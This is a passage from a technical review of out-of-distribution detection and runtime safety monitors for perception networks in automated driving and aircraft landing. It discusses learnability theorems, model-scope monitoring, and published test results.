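|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at dusk | (5, 1) | 0.02 | −5.02 | 1 |
| Figure in glare at a tunnel exit | (2, 1) | 0.27 | −2.31 | 16 |
| Plastic sheet in the wind | (1, −3) | 0.02 | −1.02 | 41 |
| Person in a bear costume | (1, 5) | 0.02 | −5.02 | 1 |

All three scores separate the glare from the pedestrian at dusk. The plastic sheet gets the same softmax value as the pedestrian because softmax depends only on the difference between the raw scores, which is 4 in both cases. Energy and the Mahalanobis distance do detect the sheet. None of the three scores detects the costume, because the network gives it features typical of an animal.

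Other detectors measure closeness to the training data differently. A *nearest-neighbour* detector stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new input to the *k*-th closest one. It assumes nothing about the shape of a class, but takes memory and search time. *Activation boxes* record the lowest and highest value of each feature over groups of training images, and flag an input that falls outside every box. Suppose the box for pedestrians runs from 4 to 8 on the first feature and from 0 to 2 on the second, and the box for animals runs from 0 to 2 on the first and from 4 to 8 on the second. The glare and the sheet fall outside both boxes and are flagged, but the costume falls inside the box for animals and is not.

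*Reconstruction error* is a score computed without the perception network. Developers train a second network, an *autoencoder*, to compress each training image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from it. The score is the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one, which should be larger for unfamiliar images. Ferreira and colleagues consider this score more likely to detect unusual content than simple statistics such as brightness. They also warn that two networks trained on the same images may learn different features, so the autoencoder may accurately rebuild an image that the perception network gets wrong.

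Newer detectors use *vision-language models*, which learn from images and accompanying text. The most widely used is CLIP, which turns images and phrases into lists of numbers that are similar when the phrase fits the image. The simplest detector needs no training images of the classes. The user supplies the class names, and the detector compares the image with each name, applies softmax to the similarities and flags the image if the largest value is low.

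This changes what "out-of-distribution" means. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that, because CLIP has learned from so many images, an input now counts as OOD when it fits none of the class names, rather than when it is new relative to the training data. CLIP may have learned from thousands of pictures of people in bear costumes and match this one to "pedestrian", which would be better than flagging it as OOD. But if the list of class names also contains "animal", the image may fit that name just as well. An engineer could add "person in an animal costume" to the list, but would have to think of the scenario first, and it would then no longer be unknown.

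### Why no detector works for every unknown

Better scores can improve OOD detection only up to a limit. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examine when a detector that learns only from familiar data can succeed. They call OOD detection *learnable* if the detector's error approaches the lowest possible within a chosen family of detectors as training data increases. The error must do so for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration, at a rate that applies to them all.

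If any distribution of familiar inputs can be paired with any distribution of unfamiliar ones, OOD detection is not learnable for any family of detectors that offers more than one way of dividing inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. The difficulty is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For example, a grey smudge in fog could be a familiar pedestrian or an object that nobody has thought of. The best response depends on how common each is, and the training data contain no information about how common the unfamiliar object is.

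Fang and colleagues then exclude overlap, so that no input can come from both distributions. OOD detection is still not learnable for a family of detectors if its complexity is limited, it can flag any single input, and some of its detectors accept infinitely many inputs. Most neural networks satisfy these conditions. For fully connected networks, a common type, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a full-HD colour image consists of 6.2 million numbers, each with 256 possible values. The guarantee depends on the training data growing without limit, so it offers little assurance for any real collection of such images.

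Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed differ from one distribution to another. Even under this definition, ruling out overlap between familiar and new data does not guarantee that OOD detection is learnable. Two possible worlds could produce the same training images, with a gap between those images that contains familiar scenes the cameras happened not to record in one world and something new in the other. A detector that learns from the images must treat the gap the same way in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them.

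Detection becomes learnable if there is a minimum distance *τ* between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A nearest-neighbour detector with its threshold set at *τ* can then accept everything within *τ* of a training image and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training images fill the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove positive results for distributions whose densities change smoothly, and suggest that practical methods may work because real data have such properties.

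Even then, the amount of data is an obstacle. If an image had only ten features and each needed samples at ten different values, covering every combination would take ten billion images. The minimum distance is a harder problem for SOTIF because it has to hold for unfamiliar inputs that nobody has collected. Engineers can measure the distance between street scenes and photographs of the sea, but not the distance between street scenes and the part of area 3 that nobody has encountered. Some of those unknown inputs may be very close to familiar ones, as a brown costume may be to a brown coat.

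These theorems do not rule out a good detector for a particular kind of novelty. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere.

### Novel images with high likelihood

A *generative model* learns the distribution of the training images without labels. It assigns each image a *likelihood*, a measure of how probable the image is under the model. A monitor that flags images with a low likelihood seems to be what premise 2 requires.

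Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea with Glow, a generative model that can calculate the exact likelihood of an image. They trained it on one collection of small images and tested it on another. The table gives the average bits per value in the image, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images from another collection |
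|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The unfamiliar images got the higher likelihood in both tests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value makes the density at an average house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as at an average familiar image. Two other types of generative model gave the same result, and so did Glow when trained on faces or on ImageNet. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to animals and vehicles. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the difference by the mean and variance of the pixel values in each collection.

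An image can have a high likelihood under a generative model and still be atypical. Suppose a coin lands on heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts, and anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. Nearly all observed sequences contain around 90 heads because there are vastly more of these sequences, although each one is less probable than 100 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes testing whether an input belongs to the model's typical set instead of whether its likelihood is high. The test succeeded in many of the difficult cases, but its results for the same two image collections varied drastically between generative models.

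Li and colleagues show that the problem would remain even with a perfect generative model. The probability that an image is unfamiliar depends on its likelihood under both the familiar and unfamiliar distributions, and a generative model gives only its likelihood under the familiar one. In their example, familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow a curve of the same shape centred on 2. If the model has the correct centre, its likelihood separates them with an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left raises the AUROC to about 0.92, although the model then describes the familiar data very badly. The shift helps because the unfamiliar data lie to the right, which nobody could have learned from the familiar data alone.

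### What a classifier does not learn

Li and colleagues mainly criticize detectors that use a classifier's outputs or features. Such a detector measures whether the network is uncertain about the label or whether the features are unusual, neither of which is the same as whether the image comes from another distribution. A classifier is trained only to separate its own classes, so it may discard the details that would reveal a new class.

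A network trained to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks did so with 95% accuracy, but when it was shown dogs, the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of only 0.537. The features that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks do not separate cats from dogs. Detection could fail in the same way on the bear costume, because a network that learns to tell people from dogs and horses by fur and outline need not learn features that distinguish real fur from artificial fur.

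A detector can also make the opposite error, flagging a familiar image as unknown because it is hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network's uncertainty is justified. When Li and colleagues tested how well these photographs could be distinguished from images of new classes, the AUROC fell to around 0.6. On the road, a parent carrying a child or a cyclist pushing a bicycle might cause false alarms for this reason.

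Li and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than ten percentage points on average by selecting the features that best separated ImageNet from a particular collection of unfamiliar images, but the best features for one collection made the detector worse on others. Developers who do not know what the unfamiliar images will be cannot make this selection.

They also tested several common remedies:

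- *Outlier exposure* trains the network to be unsure about a sample of unfamiliar images. It improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on distorted images of known classes by over 10%. A car with such a network might flag more strange objects and recognise fewer pedestrians in the rain.
- An additional class for "anything else" works only for objects similar to the examples in it. A network with the classes "keyboard" and "porcupine" and an extra class made from cups and skyscrapers could reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.
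- Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, whether or not unfamiliar objects exist. In a small experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection became worse as the training set grew.
- Larger networks trained on more varied images do help, but slowly.

Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error no detector could remove by training a linear classifier on a network's features for both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector never has the unfamiliar images to train on. With the largest network they tested, which had been trained on images from across the internet, the classifier's AUROC on new classes similar to those in ImageNet was still more than five percentage points short of perfect. The detectors in use did worse. Li and colleagues call the classifier's shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, because a non-linear classifier or features from earlier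 layers might recover some of it.

The criticism applies most strongly to classifiers that learn only a few classes. A network trained to distinguish hundreds of kinds of object needs a wider range of features, and a new object is more likely to differ in at least one of them. Li and colleagues also think it is a mistake to want every shift flagged. Designers make networks insensitive to changes such as the position of an object, and they usually want a network to recognise a pedestrian in an unfamiliar street rather than report that the street is new. As a network gets better at ignoring such shifts, its outputs reveal less about them.

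### Near and far novelty

Benchmarks such as OpenOOD, a public collection of detectors and test images, separate *near* from *far* novelty, as do the tests by Hofman and colleagues. Miyai and colleagues observe that the unfamiliar images in the usual ImageNet test have mostly had very different content from the familiar ones, which makes the task easier. Detectors based on CLIP have reached about 99% on simple tests with only one familiar class. Researchers have therefore begun to split ImageNet's own classes into known and unknown ones, which is how open-set recognition has long been tested. Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection have now largely merged.

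On ImageNet, none of the methods listed earlier from Hofman and colleagues' 2026 comparison had an AUROC above 0.80 for near novelty or 0.83 for far novelty. DDU, the weakest of them for near novelty, scores features much as the Mahalanobis detector does. Li and colleagues' results show how many unfamiliar images a detector with such AUROC values can miss at a fixed threshold. They tested 14 networks with softmax, energy and two similar scores, and set the threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of familiar images. On average, the detector missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

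Premise 2 is therefore plausible for OOD scores when the novelty is far, as when mud covers the lens or the image is unlike any street. It is unreliable when the novelty is near, as when an ordinary street contains one unfamiliar thing, and most of what engineers would want a monitor to find in area 3 is of this kind. A person 100 pixels tall and 40 wide covers only 0.2% of a full-HD image, so an unfamiliar costume barely changes a score for the whole image, such as an average reconstruction error. Scoring each detected object separately avoids this dilution, but works only if the network has detected the person.

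## Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Premise 3 of the argument for a monitor is that high scores identify the inputs the network gets wrong. Researchers can examine it separately from premise 2 by imagining a detector that recognises every unfamiliar input and counting how many of the network's errors it would catch.

### The scope of a model

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the *model scope* of a network as the set of inputs on which it is right. If *f*(*x*) is the network's output for an input *x* and Ω(*x*) is the correct output, the scope is

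*D*_f = { *x* | *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }

Any input outside this set is *out of model scope*, and a perfect monitor would flag exactly those inputs. Retraining the network can change its scope even if the training images stay the same, whereas whether an input is OOD depends only on the training data.

A network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one, so there are four combinations.

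| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Pedestrian at dusk, detected | Person printed on a bus, labelled "pedestrian" |
| Unfamiliar input | Person in a bear costume, detected | Person in a bear costume, missed |

A perfect OOD detector flags the bear costume whether or not the network has detected the person wearing it. It does not flag the bus, so it misses an error that makes the car brake.

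Developers cannot look up Ω(*x*), so they have to rely on labels. If those labels are wrong, the bus would count as inside the network's scope. Looking for errors instead of novelty therefore helps in case D only after somebody has corrected the labels.

Guérin and colleagues prefer the model scope partly because nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test images, their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Labelling these images as OOD requires choosing a brightness threshold, but checking whether the outputs are right does not. But the correct output is not always clear. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one of the brightest images, originally of a dog, should still count as a dog.

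### A perfect detector of unfamiliar images

Guérin and colleagues then tested how well an input's novelty indicates that a network's output is wrong. They used three collections of small images as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has a hundred classes) and SVHN (which contains house numbers). They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained *adversarial attacks*, images that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. They tested two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, on each of the resulting 27 OOD datasets, for a total of 54 tests.

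The researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector, which was easy because they knew which set each image came from. In the tests with new classes, the network misclassified every image the detector flagged, since it had no label for those classes. But in the median test the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and all the missed errors were on familiar images. Under covariate shift and adversarial attack, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

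The accuracies for brightened images help explain this. The following table is for a hypothetical test that adds various unfamiliar images to 10,000 familiar ones, of which the network gets 630 wrong, as theirs did on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images added | Errors a perfect OOD detector catches | Flags that mark an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of new classes | 10,000 of 10,630 (94%) | 100% |
| 10,000 brightened by a factor of 3 | 4,480 of 5,110 (88%) | 45% |
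| 100 of new classes | 100 of 730 (14%) | 100% |

The last row matters most for a car because ordinary driving is much closer to this mix than to one in which half the images are new. The detector is perfect, as in the first row, but it catches only 14% of the errors because unfamiliar images are rare. A figure such as 93% is therefore a poor guide to the share of errors that an OOD detector would catch on the road. An error on something unfamiliar could still be more dangerous than a typical one, and a count of errors does not measure that.

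*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticizes the related habit of testing for failures using only new classes, for which the correct label changes. The paper considers it unrealistic for most applications to assume that shifts which preserve the correct label cause no failures. The bear costume is a shift of this kind.

### Why monitors change rank

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors on the 54 tests. Four were maximum softmax probability, energy, the Mahalanobis distance and activation boxes. The other two were softmax and energy, each combined with ReAct, which caps unusually high activations. Ranking the monitors by how well they detected OOD images gave a different order from ranking them by how well they detected errors. Activation boxes clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead in detecting OOD images. The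 benefit of ReAct was also easier to see in error detection.

The rankings change because the target determines which flags count as false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags a familiar photograph of a dog that the network has labelled "cat". The flag is correct if the monitor is meant to find errors, but a false alarm if it is meant to find unfamiliar images. A monitor that responds to the network's mistakes therefore looks worse in an OOD test than it would in use.

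*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) shows how large the effect can be on ImageNet. It compares softmax with GradNorm, a detector that uses the network's gradients. Each detector is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, and the comparison measures the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. Softmax was 27.5% worse when all of ImageNet's validation images counted as in-distribution, but 16.6% better when only the correctly classified ones did. Softmax tends to give misclassified images low confidence, so accepting 95% of a set that includes many of them requires a threshold low enough to let many unfamiliar images through.

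For reasons like these, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, evaluates monitors only by whether they reject wrong outputs.

The same reasoning suggests fitting a monitor only to training images that the network classifies correctly. Developers usually fit it to all of them. Guérin and colleagues' ResNet misclassified only 127 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, but these tended to be outliers that stretched the activation boxes. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of flags that were correct. However, this would not exclude the bus if its label agrees with the network's mistake.

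### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested OOD and model-scope monitoring side by side on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They placed three monitors in series:

- The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the specified approach path.
- The OOD monitor measures four properties of the image, namely brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and flags values that are extreme compared with the training images.
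- The model-scope monitor draws activation boxes around the network's internal values for correct training detections, and flags detections outside them.

Only the model-scope monitor uses anything the network has computed. Dario and colleagues classify monitors by this difference because an unusual internal value may come from an unusual image or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly. Under their classification, softmax, energy and the Mahalanobis distance are model-scope monitors, although most researchers call them OOD detectors.

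They judged the monitors by three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). In the simplified form used for the runway images, each is a share of all *n* test images:

- *Safety gain* = (images with a wrong output that the monitor flags) / *n*
- *Residual hazard* = (images with a wrong output that the monitor accepts) / *n*
- *Availability cost* = (images with a correct output that the monitor flags) / *n*

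Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. Dario and colleagues counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew any false box. To count as correct, a box had to overlap the true one by at least 70%. The table gives their results on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network had not seen in training. The last column is calculated from the others.

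| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Flagged images with a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD and model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together, the three monitors roughly halved the hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105, but they also rejected correct outputs on 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

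The last column directly tests premise 3, and the OOD monitor does badly. The network was wrong on 20% of all images and on 21% of those the OOD monitor flagged, so a flagged image was barely more likely than average to have a wrong output. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have achieved nearly the same safety gain. Among the images that the ODD and model-scope monitors accept, about 18% have a wrong output, and that share is still about 18% after the OOD monitor rejects another 13% of all images. The hazard therefore falls mainly because the system uses fewer images.

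This result comes from a crude detector that uses only four overall image properties, and a better one might show a stronger link between novelty and error. The loss of availability also includes images from outside the ODD, about 16% of the total, on which the network happened to be right. Rejecting those images is correct, because the system is not specified to operate there.

### Corrupted images and combined monitors

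The OOD monitor did much better when Dario and colleagues corrupted the same images. They applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths. These are the results at the highest strength.

| Corruption | Wrong outputs without a monitor | OOD monitor: safety gain | OOD monitor: availability cost | Model-scope monitor: safety gain | Model-scope monitor: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
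| Brightness | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
| Defocus blur | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.384 | 0.130 | 0.154 |
| Fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Frosted blur | 0.407 | 0.284 | 0.433 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

The OOD monitor caught every error under strong brightness, defocus blur and noise because it rejected every image. Rejecting everything is sensible under noise, when four in five outputs are wrong. In fog, the network was still right on 71% of the images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Dario and colleagues accept the rejection of correct outputs because such corruptions are rare in practice. Their operational design domain (ODD) also excludes fog, but their ODD monitor had no weather data to check for it.

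The OOD monitor's success depended on whether the corruption changed one of the four properties it checked. Under medium-strength frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of the images, and the monitor caught errors on only 6.0% of the images.

The model-scope monitor, the most selective of the three on ordinary images, caught few errors on corrupted ones. Dario and colleagues explain that it relies on the network's internal values, which the corruption also disturbs. It also checks only the boxes the network draws, so it probably had nothing to flag when noise hid the runway completely. They recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first, then using the model-scope monitor for finer distinctions. Their results support this order for a damaged camera or bad weather. On ordinary images, however, the OOD monitor's flags were so weakly related to errors that it would probably be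 better to set its limits wide enough that it rarely intervenes.

Theoretical work also supports keeping the two scores separate. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that several ways of formulating the decision to accept or reject an output lead to the same class of optimal strategies, and contrasts these strategies with the single uncertainty score that existing OOD methods use. A single score puts a familiar but ambiguous image on the same scale as an unfamiliar but confidently classified one.

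Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested two scores with separate thresholds, accepting an image only if it passed both. They measured the share of accepted images that were unfamiliar or misclassified, averaged over all rates of accepting familiar images. On ImageNet with far novelty, this risk was 0.098 for softmax alone and 0.077 when they added the Mahalanobis distance. With near novelty, it fell only from 0.241 to 0.226. Adding a second score cannot worsen this measure, because the calculation picks the best pair of thresholds on the test images, so a small gain is weak evidence that the score helps. A person in a costume on an ordinary street is an example of near novelty, where a second score helps least.

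Adding two scores together is less reliable. Li and colleagues summed the softmax score and the Mahalanobis distance in their critique of OOD detection. The sum improved detection of texture images for some networks but gave no clear advantage on wildlife photographs or on new classes similar to ImageNet's.

### Features that support an output

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of monitor, which checks whether the network has found the image features that its output should depend on. The proposal responds to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which asks developers to monitor a system's internal representation of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs.

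The network locates the four corners of a runway. It divides the image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. An algorithm then expresses each description as a combination of at most eight of 512 recurring patterns, called *atoms*. Some atoms respond to runway edges or threshold markings, others to the colours of a particular satellite service's images.

Valentin and colleagues separated the two kinds using images from four sources, two satellite services and two simulators. They called an atom "contentful" if it occurred about equally often in all four, and "stylistic" if its frequency varied more than the median. The network's final calculation placed about 82% of its weight on contentful atoms, which they regard as evidence that it relies on the runway rather than the look of the images. However, a version trained from scratch placed 80% on them and made much larger errors,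 so this share does not show how accurate a network is.

The monitor treats an output as unsupported by default, and each of a selected set of atoms can only raise trust in it. Using 34 of the 512 atoms, the monitor separated images with a runway from images without one with an AUROC of 0.96. Valentin and colleagues call an input "out of model scope" if the supporting features are absent, whereas Guérin and colleagues define the term by whether the output is wrong.

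Every test image with a runway counted as in scope, however badly the network located the corners. The AUROC of 0.96 therefore shows that the monitor recognises a missing runway, not a wrong output. The typical error was 1.9 pixels but the average was 4.4, so some errors were much larger, and the paper notes that errors above two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. It presents the method as a complement to OOD detection and admits that the method could mistake a feature common to all four sources, such as clear skies, for part of the runway.

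The idea would be harder to apply to a pedestrian detector. A runway should be visible during a landing, so missing runway features are suspicious, but missing pedestrian features are normal because most street images contain no pedestrian in the car's path. If the network processes the bear costume as an animal, its internal features support its output. The person on the bus has all the features of a pedestrian, so the monitor would accept that output too.

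### Errors nobody can collect in advance

The best argument for keeping OOD detection, even when the aim is to catch errors, is that developers can count errors only on images they already have. An error-based test of a pedestrian monitor includes the network's failures at dusk, in rain and in any other conditions that somebody has recorded and labelled. It leaves out the area 3 failures caused by things nobody has recorded, so a monitor chosen for its high score may be good only at catching the failures engineers already know about.

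In their critique, Li and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can choose representative examples for the extra "anything else" class if the novelties differ each time, as they do in autonomous driving.

Guérin and colleagues answer part of this argument by recommending that error-based tests include OOD images, which they say researchers rarely do. A monitor's score then improves when it rejects a wrong output on an unfamiliar image, but not when it rejects a correct one. But somebody still has to choose the unfamiliar images, which only stand in for the unknown inputs. Tests of OOD detectors have the same weakness.

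OOD detection therefore adds a different reason to be careful rather than a better test. Suppose a network was wrong on 1% of 10,000 familiar test images. The developers can reasonably estimate a 1% risk of error for another image of the same kind, but they have no estimate for an image of a person in a bear costume. An OOD flag can indicate that the measured error rate may not apply, even when the output is right. This justifies some caution, such as a lower speed, but it doesn't establish premise 3, which requires the flagged outputs to be wrong.

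### From a wrong output to a hazard

Some wrong outputs are harmless, so a monitor that detects every wrong output is still not a hazard monitor. For example, a network's failure to detect a pedestrian on the pavement usually has no consequences. Guerin and colleagues therefore define safety gain and the other two measures, in general, by what the whole system does after an output rather than by whether the output is correct.

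They demonstrated the difference in a driving simulator, with a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. The monitor flagged images with too little contrast and bounding boxes that appeared suddenly, and any flag stopped the car for the rest of the run. They ran 53 simulations of 220 frames each, with disturbances such as smoke and sun flare. On individual images, the monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors, with an availability cost of only 0.065, or about 14 false alarms in 220 frames. Over whole runs, it prevented half of the accidents but reduced availability by 80%, because one false alarm was enough to stop the car. The 80% is probably too pessimistic, since a real car could slow down and drive on, but the image-by-image figures don't show the problem at all.

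Rejecting a correct output can be dangerous. In another of their experiments, a drone had to choose an emergency landing place, and a monitor rejected places that looked unsafe. If the monitor wrongly rejected a good place, the drone might have to use a worse one or open its parachute where it was. The safety gain was 0.805 when they judged each candidate place separately and 0.108 when they judged the place finally chosen. For some images it was negative. A car that brakes hard because of a false alarm similarly endangers the driver behind.

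Most errors on the road may be harmless. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) evaluated monitors on street images, first counting every image with a missed object, then only those with a missed car in the zone directly ahead. Safety gain and residual hazard together came to roughly 40–47% of images in the first evaluation and 0.4–0.6% in the second. A perfect model-scope monitor would have flagged about a hundred times as many images as this hazard required. The true ratio is smaller because the second count leaves out other hazards, such as a pedestrian about to step into the road. Even a missed car is not immediately dangerous in the paper's example. The tracking software loses the car only after nine missed frames in a row, and a crash follows after five more, for a total of 1.4 seconds at ten frames a second.

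Hazards can also arise when the network is right. In every frame, it may draw a correct box around the car reversing along the motorway, but the planning software reacts too late because it was designed on the assumption that traffic ahead moves forwards. Even a perfect model-scope monitor would not flag any of these images, because the network's outputs are correct.

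## Test results for monitors on driving perception

A street scene is a harder test for a monitor than a photograph of a single object, because most of the image is ordinary even when something in it is new. Over several years, Jens Henriksson, a researcher at the Swedish engineering company Semcon, and various co-authors tested similar monitors on small photographs of objects, then on simulated roads, and then on real ones. Their results, together with tests of object detectors, give some idea of how far premises 2 and 3 hold for driving.

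### Supervisors on a network in training

In 2019, Henriksson and colleagues examined whether a better network is also easier to monitor. They trained two image classifiers, VGG16 and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 for 300 *epochs*, or passes through the training data. Every ten epochs, they tested two monitors, maximum softmax probability and OpenMax, using Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as the source of unfamiliar images. They trained each network three times: once on the original images, once with randomly altered copies, and once with altered copies and a learning rate that changed during training. The table gives the results for the most accurate epoch of each run.

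| Network and training | Accuracy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, plain | 86.1% | 0.805 | 0.808 |
| VGG16, altered copies | 91.2% | 0.845 | 0.853 |
| VGG16, copies and changing rate | 92.0% | 0.814 | 0.840 |
| DenseNet, plain | 89.8% | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| DenseNet, altered copies | 93.1% | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| DenseNet, copies and changing rate | 94.6% | 0.875 | 0.860 |

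Across all epochs, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy, so developers who improve a network can expect some improvement in its monitor. The third row is an exception, since the most accurate VGG16 was harder to monitor than the one before it. The monitors also missed a larger share of unfamiliar images in the most accurate epochs. Henriksson and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting, in which a network adapts to details of its training images and becomes overconfident about others. Another cause is that some classes occur in both collections, so a few of the images counted as unfamiliar were in fact familiar. The finding is still a problem for developers, who would normally release the most accurate version.

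The extended study, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, used four networks and a third monitor, ODIN, which makes a tiny change to each image that affects familiar images more than unfamiliar ones. It also added house numbers and random noise as unfamiliar images. The monitors had to reject between 46% and 72% of the familiar images to catch 95% of the Tiny ImageNet images, depending on the network and monitor. For house numbers the range was 10% to 67%, and for noise it was 0.5% to almost 100%.

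The worst results for noise all came from VGG16. Its AUROC was about 0.06 with ODIN and OpenMax and 0.33 with softmax, so these monitors usually scored noise as more familiar than a photograph. According to the study, this happened because the noise activated the network more strongly than the training images had. Noise differs from a photograph about as much as an image can, and the monitors mostly detected it well on the other three networks.

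Results also differed between nearly identical networks. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, AUROC varied by up to 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and 20 on house numbers. The training results did not indicate which versions would be easy to monitor. Poor tuning might explain the variation for ODIN and OpenMax, but not for softmax, which has no settings to tune. A monitor's test result therefore applies only to the exact weights used in the test, so a carmaker that retrains a network for a software update would have to test the monitor again.

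### Risk and coverage

A safety engineer wants to know how many errors remain after a monitor has rejected some outputs, and AUROC does not show this. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) therefore describes a monitor by its risk and coverage, where *coverage* is the share of predictions that the monitor accepts.

He applies them mainly to *semantic segmentation*, in which a network assigns every pixel a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of pixels shared by the prediction and the correct label, divided by the number that belong to either. *Risk* is one minus the IoU. Suppose 100 pixels show a pedestrian, and the network labels 90 of them as pedestrian, along with 20 background pixels. The IoU is 90/120, so the risk is 0.25. If a monitor rejects 15 of the background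 pixels and 5 of the correct ones, the IoU over the remaining pixels is 85/100 and the risk falls to 0.15.

Engineers can write requirements in these terms. For one network on its own training images, Henriksson could reduce the risk to 0.05 by accepting only 62% of the pixels, which would meet a requirement of 95% IoU. If the requirement were 98%, no threshold could meet it, and the developers would have to train the network further, relax the requirement or restrict the ODD.

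The measure has a weakness, because it does not count rejected pixels towards the risk. If the network labels a whole pedestrian "road" and the monitor rejects all those pixels, the measured risk falls, although the car still has not detected the person. Whether the rejection helps depends on how the car responds to the rejected area.

### From German streets to other roads

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, applied these measures to real street images. They took three segmentation networks that other researchers had trained on Cityscapes, and gave every pixel a Mahalanobis distance based on the network's outputs for its 19 classes. They then tested the networks on images from Karlsruhe (KITTI-360), south-east Germany (A2D2), and the United States and Israel (both BDD100K). The unknown in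 this test was another place, often with a different camera and different labelling rules. Their example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% with a coverage of at least 50%.

The table shows two of the networks, PSPNet and the larger of two DeepLab networks. AUROC here measures how well the distance separates correctly labelled pixels from wrongly labelled ones.

| Test images | IoU, PSPNet | IoU, DeepLab | AUROC, PSPNet | AUROC, DeepLab | Coverage at 15% risk, PSPNet | Coverage at 15% risk, DeepLab |
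|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 82.5% | 81.0% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, validation part | 72.8% | 74.7% | 0.76 | 0.79 | 86.2% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 | 59.4% | 68.8% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.27% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 46.9% | 57.5% | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.08% | 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 45.1% | 57.3% | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.16% | 0.07% |

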